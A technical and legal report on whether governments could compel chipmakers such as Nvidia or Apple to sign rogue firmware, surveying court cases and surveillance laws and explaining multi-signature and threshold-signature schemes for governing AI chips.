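| Order for the key | Hand over the private key, or let officials use the machine that holds it | Lavabit, an email service, in 2013 |
| Public law requiring a feature | Build the feature into every product | The 1994 US law that makes phone companies allow for wiretaps |
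| Informal pressure | Whatever the government asks, to protect a licence, a contract or a relationship with an owner | Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA secretly part-owned |

A public law does the least harm to attestation. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act and Nvidia added a location check, Nvidia could publish the new firmware's hash, and verifiers would know that it identified firmware with the check. Buyers might dislike the feature, but the chip's reports would still be true. The other routes allow a government to hide the change from verifiers.

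### The FBI and Apple

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search Farook's work iPhone and the consent of the county that owned it, but nobody had the passcode. The phone made the user wait longer after each wrong guess and might erase its data after ten. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its operating system without these protections, so that the FBI could try every passcode by computer. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed.

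The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them do their work. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (Orenstein, 2016), a ruling on a different iPhone in New York, sets out the test. An order must be in aid of the court's jurisdiction, "necessary or appropriate" for that purpose, and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." A court can still refuse an order that meets all three requirements, and in deciding it weighs three factors from *United States v. New York Telephone*. In that 1977 case, the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

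The U.S. Department of Justice set out its case in *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), and Apple (2016) answered five days later.

| Factor | The government's argument | Apple's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The company's closeness to the case | Apple designed the phone to run nothing without its signature | Apple was far removed from the matter |
| The burden on the company | Six to ten employees for two to four weeks, by Apple's own estimate, with the government paying | The software would put every iPhone user at risk, and many more orders would follow |
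| The need for its help | The FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple | Other agencies or outside experts might be able to |

The two sides also disagreed about whether a court had ever ordered a company to write code. The government's best precedent was a 1980 case in which the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an order for a phone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple replied that a technician had only typed instructions on a teletypewriter to use a tracing function the company already had. In a similar case from Pennsylvania, the work took less than a minute. Apple's distinction would not help a chipmaker much if the government supplied the firmware, because signing a finished file is closer to typing an instruction than to writing an operating system.

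The government stressed that the software would contain the phone's unique identifier, and that changing the identifier to run the software on another phone would invalidate Apple's signature. Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander answered that Apple could adapt the software to another phone of the same model in minutes. Both points were correct. A thief with the file could not have adapted it, but Apple could have, and any court with the power to do so could have ordered Apple to adapt it.

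Chip firmware usually isn't tied to one device, but a chipmaker compelled to sign a firmware file could make it read the chip's serial number and stop on any chip the order didn't cover. Nobody else could remove that check without invalidating the signature. A chipmaker that received a narrow order would have good reason to insist on including it.

Granick and Pfefferkorn (2016), in *Brief of Amici Curiae iPhone Security and Applied Cryptography Experts*, warned on behalf of seven security specialists that Apple could lose control of the software through theft, an insider or another court's order, including one from a foreign government. They also expected some people to turn off automatic updates if an update might be spyware that a government had forced a company to sign. This would be a serious problem for chipmakers, which need owners to install updates to withdraw a leaked key. A known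 case of compelled signing would give owners a defensible reason to refuse those updates.

### How the case ended

Apple turned out to be right that the FBI had other options. On 21 March 2016, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the government told the court that it had the data, and Pym withdrew the order, so no court ruled on whether the order had been lawful.

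The New York case did produce a ruling, in Apple's favour. Drug investigators wanted Apple to get past the passcode on an iPhone 5s, which Apple had done for the government at least 70 times before. Orenstein refused to order it on 29 February 2016, mainly because Congress had considered legislation requiring such help and had not adopted it. He also found that all three *New York Telephone* factors weighed against the government. The government appealed, then dropped the case in April after someone gave it the passcode. A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so another judge could decide the same question differently.

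### Is a signature speech?

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects against compelled speech as well as censorship. Programmers choose how to structure and describe their code, so Apple said that making them write it was compelled speech. The government replied that it was compelling conduct, the removal of a barrier, with only an incidental effect on speech. It added that the code would have no audience outside Apple.

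The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a brief for 46 technologists, including Martin Hellman and Ron Rivest, who helped to invent digital signatures. The technologists argued that a signature communicates the signer's endorsement of the code, so forcing Apple to sign was like forcing someone to sign a loyalty oath.

This argument overstates what a signature technically proves. The government also reasonably answered that the public can distinguish what Apple supports from what a court has made it do. But that answer fails if the order is secret, because a verifier then has no reason to suspect that the chipmaker signed unwillingly.

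A chipmaker would have a stronger argument if the government also wanted the rogue firmware to pass a hash comparison. The chipmaker might then have to add the rogue file's hash to its signed list of reference values. That list is a statement about which firmware is genuine, made to every outsider whose verifier downloads it. No court has considered this kind of order.

### An order only to sign

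In a footnote to its brief, the Justice Department said it had not asked for Apple's source code and "private electronic signature", which the FBI could use to modify the software itself, because it thought this would be "less palatable to Apple". It added that this course might mean less work for Apple's programmers, if Apple preferred it. Apple called the security implications "catastrophic." Reuters' *This Could Be the Government’s ‘Nuclear Option’ in Its Fight With Apple* (2016) quoted a person close to the government's side as saying that the department did not intend to press the point.

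The government's precedent was the case of Lavabit, an email service that Edward Snowden used. In 2013 investigators who wanted information about one user got a court order for the private key that protected all users' connections. Lavabit's owner shut the service down. An appeal court upheld the penalties for not complying, but Lavabit's lawyer, Jesse Binnall, told Reuters that it did so on procedural grounds and that the decision would have little influence elsewhere. The case also concerned a key for encrypting web traffic, not one for signing software.

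Sanchez (2016), in *How Apple Could Lose By Winning*, argued that a demand for the key or for a bare signature would be much harder to resist than the order Apple was fighting. Sanchez, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that courts routinely order people to hand over things they possess, and such an order would not conscript any engineers. The compelled-speech argument would also be weaker, because a court may be less inclined to see a signature as speech than a new piece of software.

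Apple probably keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules, but Sanchez doubted that this would protect them much. In the New York ruling, Orenstein had said the 1977 phone case was different because the agents in that case needed the company only "to step out of the way." Letting the FBI use a security module to sign its own code could fit that description. If Apple had won only because of the burden of writing software, the government could therefore still have asked for the signature instead.

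However, Orenstein refused mainly because Congress had not authorised the order. That reason had nothing to do with writing software, as the New York phone ran iOS 7 and Apple already had tools for extracting some data from phones that old. A judge who followed Orenstein would probably also refuse an order to sign the government's code, since Congress had not authorised that either. Sanchez accepted that this argument would still apply, along with the argument about the wider security risks.

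The government would also have to write working firmware. Apple had suggested that the FBI did not know enough about Apple's software to disable the passcode protections even with the source code and keys, and the Justice Department cited this as evidence that it needed Apple's help. GPU firmware would be a similar problem, since Nvidia publishes little about how it works. An order for the key would be much more useful alongside an order for the source code and help from some of the people who understand it.

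The All Writs Act would help a government obtain rogue firmware for only some purposes. The Act helps a court deal with a matter already before it, so an investigator with a warrant to search a company's AI chips might use it to demand firmware that copies the chips' logs. A court probably could not use it to exempt the government's own data centres from a treaty or to sabotage chips abroad. A government with those aims would be more likely to use intelligence powers or informal pressure.

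### Britain's notice to Apple

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group challenging the power, describes these notices as secret orders that make companies change their services so the authorities can use their surveillance powers.

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance and national security, confirmed that the British government had served Apple with a secret notice. The notice concerns access to iCloud, Apple's online storage, not firmware. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the government demanded that Apple keep the ability to read the contents of iCloud accounts. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature removes that ability by keeping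 the encryption keys on users' own devices. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025, and Martin concludes that this was probably how it complied. Nothing made public suggests that Britain has asked Apple to sign altered software.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that Apple has five grounds of challenge, one of which is that the power can't be used to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on that point, other companies covered by the Act will find it harder to object when the government tells them how secure their products may be. The Act applies to "relevant operators", a term that covers postal and telecommunications operators. A company that only sells chips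 does not obviously qualify, although one that also rents out computing over the internet might.

The dispute also shows how much a government can conceal. The Record, the news site that published Martin's article, reported in 2025 that the law would have barred Apple from confirming that a notice was why it had withdrawn the feature. When Apple went to the tribunal, the Home Office wanted even the existence of the claim kept secret. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) refused to keep the claim itself secret and published the parties' names and the subject of the case.

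In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October the Financial Times had reported a new demand, issued in September, which *Britain didn’t drop its Apple backdoor* (Constantin, 2026) describes as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026. The tribunal also refused a request from campaign groups to disclose the terms of any revised notice, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information on the subject (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

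The government lost its argument for secrecy mainly because the information was already public. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), listed newspaper reports that cited British officials, and statements by American politicians. Two members of Congress had also told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but not Congress. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that the Home Office maintained that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the notice, but the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to the press.

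Official confirmation came 21 months after the first newspaper report, even though customers could see that Apple had removed a feature and the White House had complained. A secret order to sign firmware for a few thousand chips could have no visible effect, and the chipmaker's own government would be unlikely to complain.

### Australia's and China's laws

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 comes closer to covering chipmakers. It applies to companies that make or supply equipment for use on telecommunications networks in Australia, and to those that supply the components. Whether it covers AI chips in data centres is untested. Under the Act, a technical assistance notice requires a company to use abilities it already has, while a technical capability notice, which the Attorney-General issues, requires it to build new ones. A company must comply "to the extent that the provider is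 capable of doing so." The help listed in the Act includes "removing one or more forms of electronic protection" that the company has applied.

The Act also forbids any notice that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products, defined as one that affects "a whole class of technology." The definition excludes weaknesses that a company introduces only into devices connected with a particular person. An order for rogue firmware that ran on every chip of a model would therefore seem to be unlawful. A serial-number check that confined the firmware to one suspect's chips would limit the damage and might also make the order lawful, although the Act has further safeguards for other people's information.

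China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less detailed. In English translation, Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand the necessary help. The law does not mention software, keys or signatures, and it has nothing like Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses.

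Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018 Huawei gave the US telecommunications regulator an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluding that Chinese law does not allow the authorities to make equipment makers install backdoors. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, argued in 2019 that the written limits on the state's power do little to restrain it in practice. Clarke's point matters more to a foreign verifier, which has to judge what Huawei would do if an intelligence agency asked it to sign firmware for its Ascend AI chips. Huawei could not easily fight the request in court and in the press, as Apple did in 2016.

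### Pressure without an order

A government may not need a surveillance law to compel a company if it controls something the company needs. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare in October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

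This shows that the government can get a company to stop offering its best products within days, without first winning a case like the one against Apple. It is not evidence of compelled signing, because neither company is known to have secretly altered a model. Nvidia is at least as exposed to this kind of pressure, because it needs licences to export its advanced chips to China and some other countries. An official who wanted a favour could ask for it while a licence application was pending. The company would have no order to challenge and might have nothing in writing.

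Governments can also own part of a chipmaker. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat or special rights to information, which should limit the government's ability to use it to make Intel sign rogue firmware.

Crypto AG is the clearest example of governments using ownership to control what a company makes, without needing a court or legislature to order it. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and the agencies had many of the machines designed so that they could read customers' messages. The arrangement lasted for decades, and most employees did not know about it.

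### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

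Nvidia denied the allegation, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile governments.

The denial may well be accurate, but a truthful statement about the chip's design in 2025 can't rule out a later order to sign rogue firmware. Nvidia can sign new firmware for chips it has already sold, so a government would not need a hardware backdoor, only Nvidia's signature on an update and a customer who installed it. Chinese customers can reduce the risk by refusing updates, but they would then miss security fixes.

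Nvidia can't easily prove its statement either, because outsiders can't inspect most of the firmware. The regulator had commercial and political reasons to raise doubts, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Someone who trusts neither side can learn little from the exchange except that a major buyer was willing to treat an American signature as a security risk.

### What secret orders hide

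The nearest thing to evidence about chipmakers comes from documents that Snowden leaked. In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on a US National Security Agency programme that worked with technology companies, and sometimes covertly influenced them, to make commercial products easier to spy on. Its budget request for 2013 included a plan to complete the "enabling" of certain encryption chips used in network equipment. The published version omits the chips' name and doesn't show whether the manufacturer knew or whether the work involved signed firmware.

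Other known cases involve theft or a different kind of company. The Stuxnet worm, widely believed to be the work of the United States and Israel, installed Windows drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies, Realtek and JMicron. Those keys signed Windows software, not firmware for the companies' chips. In 2009 Etisalat, a mobile operator mostly owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates, sent its BlackBerry customers spyware presented as an update. BlackBerry's maker said it had not authorised the software.

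In 2016, Reuters looked into whether the US government had ever obtained a company's source code by court order and found no known case. Several people who had argued before the secret US surveillance court, or were familiar with some of its cases, knew of none either. This is useful evidence, but it is ten years old, covers one country, and concerns source code rather than signatures.

The lack of a documented case suggests that governments have not commonly compelled chipmakers to sign firmware, because a common practice would have involved many engineers and lawyers, and some of them would probably have talked. It is much weaker evidence that this has never happened, since secrecy laws could hide one or two cases. Australia can imprison people for up to five years for revealing a notice without permission, China's law requires secrecy, and Britain's would have stopped Apple from explaining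 its own decision. A chipmaker's statement that it has never received such an order is weak evidence if the law would require it to keep one secret.

The firmware is harder to keep secret than the order to sign it. It carries the manufacturer's signature, so anyone who finds a copy can prove that someone used the key, even if nobody involved is allowed to talk. In 2016 the computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed having independent parties publicly countersign every update, so that a device would refuse a file that only the manufacturer and its government had seen. Without such a check, a file sent to a few selected machines may never reach anyone who would compare it with the official release.

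## How far does it help to require several signatures?

A chip could refuse firmware approved only by its manufacturer. A thief would then need keys from more than one organisation, and a government would have to compel or deceive more than one. Engineers call this kind of approval rule k-of-n, because any k of the n parties who can approve a file are enough.

There are two ways to require that k of n parties sign the firmware. With a multi-signature, the chip stores n public keys and counts the valid signatures that come with the firmware. With a threshold signature, the n parties hold shares of one private key, and the chip checks one ordinary signature that k of them made together.

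### Counting signatures on the chip

Petrie and Aarne include a short program for a multi-signature check in their flexHEG proposal. Its inputs are the firmware, a list of signatures with a signer's name attached to each, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number k. The program does the following:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the firmware.
2. It goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any signer who is not in the table and any signer it has already counted.
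3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash, using that signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
4. It accepts the firmware as soon as it has counted k signers, and rejects it if the list runs out first.

Suppose the table lists A, B and C, and k is 2. Firmware signed by A and C passes, but firmware with two copies of A's signature fails because the program counts A only once. Without that rule, a thief with one key could satisfy any value of k. The program compares names, not keys, so the table must not list the same public key under two names. The program also ignores version numbers, so a file that k signers once approved will always pass. The chip still needs its version counter to refuse old releases.

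Petrie and Aarne would vary the number of required signatures by type of update. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a parameter within a fixed range might need fewer approvals. They want to prevent any single party from imposing excessive restrictions on everyone else's chips, so the rule has to protect owners from the signers as well as guard against key theft.

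### Splitting one key

Threshold signatures rely on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 13, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 13 counts. For a 2-of-3 scheme, someone picks a random number, say 5, and uses it as the slope of a line:

$$f(x) = 7 + 5x \pmod{13}$$

The secret is $f(0)$. The three holders receive $f(1) = 12$, $f(2) = 4$ and $f(3) = 9$. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. Holders 1 and 2 compute $2 \times 12 - 4 = 20$, which is 7 modulo 13. Holder 1 alone knows one point, and a line passes through it for each of the 13 possible secrets, so the share reveals nothing about which is correct. A 3-of-n scheme uses a parabola instead of a line. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits.

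If the holders rebuilt the key for every signature, the complete key would keep reappearing on somebody's computer. In a threshold scheme they sign without ever rebuilding it. This is easiest with signatures of the Schnorr type, such as EdDSA, whose equations Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, set out. The private key is a number $s$, and the public key is $Q = s \cdot G$, where $G$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a practical way to get from $Q$ back to $s$. To sign a message $M$, the signer chooses a secret number $r$ and computes

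$$R = r \cdot G, \qquad \chi = H(R, Q, M), \qquad S = r + \chi s$$

The signature is $(R, S)$, and anyone can check that $S \cdot G = R + \chi \cdot Q$.

Signing only multiplies the key by the public number $\chi$ and then does an addition, so each holder can do the same with a share, and the results add up correctly. Holders 1 and 2 first multiply their shares by 2 and −1, the same factors that recovered the secret above. Each then picks a secret number and publishes the matching point on the curve. Both holders add the two points to get $R$ and use it to compute $\chi$. If $\chi$ is 5, the numbers modulo 13 are as follows.

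| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted key share | 2 × 12 → 11 | −1 × 4 → 9 | 7 |
| Secret number | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Part of the signature | 3 + 5 × 11 → 6 | 6 + 5 × 9 → 12 | 5 |

Someone with the whole key would have calculated $9 + 5 \times 7 = 44$, which also leaves 5, so the chip can't detect whether the key was whole or split. Practical schemes such as FROST add steps to stop a dishonest holder from choosing a secret number to suit what the others have published.

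If the manufacturer generates the key and hands out shares, it has held the whole key and may have kept a copy. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes a design in which each participant picks its own secret and computes a public value from it, and the joint public key is the sum of these values. Each participant first sends only a hash of its public value and reveals the value once all the hashes have arrived. Otherwise the last to answer could choose a value that gave it control of the joint key.

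Reijsbergen, Maw and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware*, applied threshold signing to smart electricity meters, partly to protect against an intruder who obtains the firmware-signing key from the manufacturer's server. A consortium signs each update, and the meter's bootloader checks one ECDSA signature, which is no harder to verify than one from a single signer. They tested the system on a development board with a modified bootloader.

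### Which construction suits a chip?

| | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the chip | The boot code has to store n keys and count signatures | None, if the chip already accepts that type of signature |
| Record of who approved | Each signature identifies a signer | The signature shows only that at least k holders took part |
| Replacing a signer | Change the list in every chip | Issue new shares of the same key |

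Boot code in read-only memory can't be changed to require several signatures, so a multi-signature at the first stage of boot has to wait for new chips. A threshold signature could in principle protect chips already sold, if the manufacturer split its existing key among several holders and deleted the original. This would reduce the risk of theft, but a rival state could not confirm the deletion. Petrie and Aarne also note that a signer can easily prove that it signed an update, but proving that it did not would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key.

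Storage is only a minor obstacle to requiring several signatures. In Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, an ML-DSA-87 public key takes 2,592 bytes, and CHIPS Alliance gives the signature's size as 4,627 bytes. Five keys and three signatures would take about 27 kilobytes, which is small compared with an AI chip's firmware.

The record of who signed matters more for governed chips. If rogue firmware turned up with the signatures of A and C, anyone could see whose keys had signed it. With a threshold signature, every holder could deny having taken part. The holders could also sign separate statements of approval, but a dishonest group would leave those out.

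Threshold signatures make it easier to replace a holder. The holders can draw a new line through the same secret, such as $7 + x$, which gives shares of 8, 9 and 10. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no change. An old share doesn't work with a new one: 12 and 9 give $2 \times 12 - 9 = 15$, which leaves 2 instead of 7. But two former holders who kept their old shares can still recover 7 from them, so new shares help only if fewer than k of the old ones have leaked.

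### What the arithmetic promises

Suppose an attacker gains control of each holder's key with probability $p$, and that the holders' risks are independent. The chance that the attacker gets at least k of the n keys is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

For 2-of-3 with $p$ at 5%, this is $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3$, or about 0.7%. A similar sum gives the chance that too few holders are available to sign. The table assumes that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time. The 5% and 10% figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real risks.

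| Rule | Attacker can sign | Signing is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If any one of three keys is enough to sign, an attacker is almost three times as likely to succeed as with a single key. Requiring every holder to sign protects best against theft but lets any one of them block an update. A 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 in both columns but requires finding two more trustworthy organisations.

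The harm from a blocked signature depends on what the holders sign. A firmware release can usually wait a few days, unless it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Chips that need regular licences would stop working if the signers were away for too long. If two holders in a 2-of-3 scheme lost their keys for good, the chips could never accept another update, like the laptops in the Dasharo case.

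The low percentages depend on the holders' failures being independent. Suppose two of the three holders are in the same country, and the 5% is the chance that its government orders both of them to sign. Two signatures are enough under a 2-of-3 rule, so the risk is 5%, the same as with a single key. Under a 3-of-5 rule with two holders in that country, the government still needs a third signature. The risk is then 0.7%, compared with 0.1% if all five were independent. If three of the five are in the same country, the risk is 5% again.

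A government can also block signing by ordering the holders it controls to refuse. It needs to control $n-k+1$ holders, which means two under 2-of-3 and three under 3-of-5. The number of separate jurisdictions therefore matters more than the number of companies, and choosing those jurisdictions is a political question.

Shared equipment has a similar effect. If all three holders use the same model of hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a way to use the keys in that model, the risk under 2-of-3 rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. Adding more holders with the same module would not bring it below 1%. The formula Mavroudis and colleagues use to calculate the safety of their design also assumes independent failures, and they tell operators to choose chips from separate suppliers.

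### What companies do now

Many hardware security modules can require a quorum of staff, for example three of five people with smart cards, before using a key. This makes it harder for a single employee to misuse the key. But the complete key is inside the module, and all five people usually work for the same company, so a court order or a threat to that company reaches all of them. Thales sells modules for protecting the keys that sign Caliptra firmware, and supports keeping them in several locations.

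Spreading a key over several machines has the same limitation if one operator controls them all. Mavroudis and colleagues built a signing device from 120 tamper-resistant chips and found that splitting the work among them slowed signing by less than 1%. An attacker who planted a backdoor in some of the chips could not extract the key. But malware on a computer authorized to use the device could still make it sign whatever the attacker wanted.

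Caliptra goes further by requiring signatures from both the manufacturer and the chip's owner. How much this protects the chip depends on whether its fuses hold a hash of the owner's public key. Caliptra's boot code reads an owner key from the firmware file and uses it to verify the owner's signature. If the fuses hold the hash, the boot code refuses firmware whose owner key doesn't match it. If they don't, anyone who can write to the chip's storage can supply their own owner key. The chip will still start, but its attestations will show the change.

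CHIPS Alliance includes the hash of the owner's key in the chip's measurements, along with whether that hash is in the fuses, so a verifier can distinguish a chip that enforces the owner's signature from one that only reports it. CHIPS Alliance also has both the manufacturer and the owner sign the list that authorises firmware elsewhere on the chip.

The owner's signature is useful against a compelled manufacturer. A foreign cloud company that had fused its own key into its chips could refuse to sign an update it didn't trust, and the update would not run. The owner's signature doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner, because an owner who gets hold of the manufacturer's key can produce both signatures and install firmware without a licence check. The regulator could instead replace the owner as the second signer by fusing its own key before the sale. Every release would then need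 the approval of both the manufacturer and the regulator.

Each party signs Caliptra's firmware twice, with ECDSA and a quantum-resistant scheme, and OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes a similar pairing. Using two algorithms protects against a mathematical break in one of them, but it doesn't add a second decision-maker if the same company holds both keys.

OpenTitan also divides the software between two parties, each with control over its own part, as with Intel and MSI. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip's owner signs the bootloader and the operating system's kernel, and the chip's creator or current owner must endorse a new owner's keys. This is not a k-of-n rule, because a thief with the owner's key can replace the owner's software without anyone else's approval.

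There is less public information about Nvidia's chips. The product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation for the GPU's firmware, but not a second signature.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break Schnorr signatures and ECDSA, so chipmakers are adding quantum-resistant schemes to boot code that will have to last for years. Petrie and Aarne also want quantum-resistant signatures for flexHEG. Multi-signatures need no further cryptography, since the chip just verifies several of the new signatures, but threshold signing is harder to adapt.

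ML-DSA is similar to a Schnorr signature. The signer picks a random value $\mathbf{y}$ and computes $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{y} + c\,\mathbf{s}_1$, where $c$ depends on the message and $\mathbf{s}_1$ is part of the private key. Because $\mathbf{y}$ comes from a limited range, results near the edge would reveal something about the key, so the signer discards them and tries again. ML-DSA-65, the middle of three security levels, takes about five attempts on average. One of the tests for whether to discard a result involves another part of the private key, $\mathbf{s}_2$. Holders of key shares have to carry out this test together without revealing their shares, which can take many rounds of messages.

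Some designers avoid the problem by changing the signature. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes two such approaches. The first hides the shares behind so much random noise that signatures grow to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size. The second, used in schemes such as Ringtail, produces signatures in a format that standard verifiers reject. Neither would work with a chip whose read-only memory contains the standard ML-DSA check.

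*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) keeps the standard format. For about 32% of random values, $\mathbf{s}_2$ cannot affect the result of the test, so the holders can search for such values in advance and skip the joint test when they sign. Signing then takes two rounds of messages if most of the holders are honest. Earlier schemes in the paper's comparison take from three rounds per attempt to as many as 29, and those with few rounds work only for small groups. A one-round version of TALUS relies on a trusted enclave, a protected area inside a processor, which again requires trust in another chipmaker.

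Each signature made without the test gives away a little information about the key. Kao and Chang show that an attacker could recover an ML-DSA-65 key after about a billion signatures, and they require a new key after roughly 16,000. A busy web service would reach that limit quickly, but a chipmaker that signed ten files a week would take more than 30 years. The number of rounds hardly matters for firmware either, because the signers can take all day. The greater concern is that the security argument is new, while a chip may have to trust the key for its whole life. For the strongest attack they know of that uses fewer signatures than the limit, Kao and Chang have proved only that it takes at least $2^{49}$ to $2^{58}$ steps. Their argument that it would take far more rests on a model.

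LMS, the other quantum-resistant option in Caliptra, is even harder to share. An LMS private key is a large set of one-time keys, 32,768 in each of Caliptra's trees, and signing two different files with the same one-time key can allow forgeries. The signature consists of hashes, which can't be combined by addition the way parts of a Schnorr signature can. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient k-of-n scheme in which each party stores only a small amount of data.

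They do think parties could start out with shares of all the one-time keys. In Caliptra's version of LMS, each one-time key has 51 chains of 16 values, and a signature reveals one value from each chain. Shares of every value, at 24 bytes each, would take about 640 megabytes per holder for each tree, which a firmware signer could easily store. The difficulty is in managing the shares, because whoever prepares them has the whole key, and the holders must never use a one-time key twice. In a 3-of-5 scheme, one dishonest holder could sign one file with two colleagues and a second file with the other two, using the same one-time key for both.

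A chip with Caliptra accepts a signature from any one LMS tree that the manufacturer has not revoked, so keeping the trees in different places is not multi-party signing either.

On a chip that requires both an ECDSA and a quantum-resistant signature, a simpler way to get the benefit is to share only the ECDSA key. Several parties could do this with existing threshold schemes while the manufacturer keeps the other key whole. Nobody could then sign firmware that the chip would accept without k of the ECDSA holders. This protection would last until someone built a quantum computer able to break ECDSA, after which the manufacturer's key would again be the only safeguard.

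Standards for threshold schemes are some way off. NIST published its first report on them in March 2019 and its call for submissions in January 2026. By October it had gathered 60 preview descriptions in three rounds, including FROST for Schnorr signatures, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS for ML-DSA, and Haystack and TALH for hash-based signatures. The teams behind Mithril and TALUS reported that patents may apply to their designs. NIST had put off setting deadlines for the full submissions until after the third round, and in the call it commits to analysing the schemes, not to standardizing them.

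### Approving a file that nobody else can read

A signer who can't read the firmware can't tell whether it contains a backdoor. Nvidia keeps most of its GPU firmware closed, so a regulator or foreign company asked to approve a release might receive only a binary file and a description of it. A government that had compelled Nvidia to add a backdoor would not need to compel the other signers if it could describe the release as a security fix. Requiring their signatures would still help somewhat, because at least k parties would have a copy of the file to compare with firmware they later found on chips.

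Approval means more when signers can read the source code. The security firm NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's code and found several flaws in the part that creates identities for other components of the chip. A signer could commission a similar review before approving a release. But reviews are slow and expensive, and even good reviewers can miss a carefully hidden flaw.

The signers also have to know that the binary matches the source code they reviewed. If they all receive the file from the manufacturer's build server, an intruder on that server can alter the firmware before anyone signs it. The signers' hashes would all match, so they would have no reason to object. In an attack that came to light in 2020, intruders altered SolarWinds's software in this way, and the company signed it.

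The defence is for each signer to compile the source code on its own computers and sign only if the resulting hash matches the other signers' hashes. This requires a deterministic build, in which the same source always produces the same file. Mavroudis and colleagues recommend such builds, audits and public code because their 120-chip signing device does not check the software it runs. Signers who all use the same compiler would still share any flaw in it.

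### Where the check is stored

A k-of-n rule doesn't help against someone who can replace the code that enforces it. If the rule is in firmware, and the boot code accepts that firmware with the manufacturer's signature alone, the manufacturer or a thief with its key can sign a version without the rule. Petrie's licensing scheme has this weakness, however many regulators have to sign each licence. To bind the manufacturer, the rule has to be in read-only memory, with the signers' keys or a hash of them in fuses.

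Updates can also weaken the rule itself. Petrie and Aarne would let an approved update change who the signers are and how many must agree. The rule has to be changeable because organisations close and keys leak, but k signers could use such an update to remove everyone else and set k to 1. Requiring more signatures to change the rule would make this harder, as long as the chip can reliably tell which updates affect the rule. An update presented as changing only a parameter might exploit a bug to change much more.

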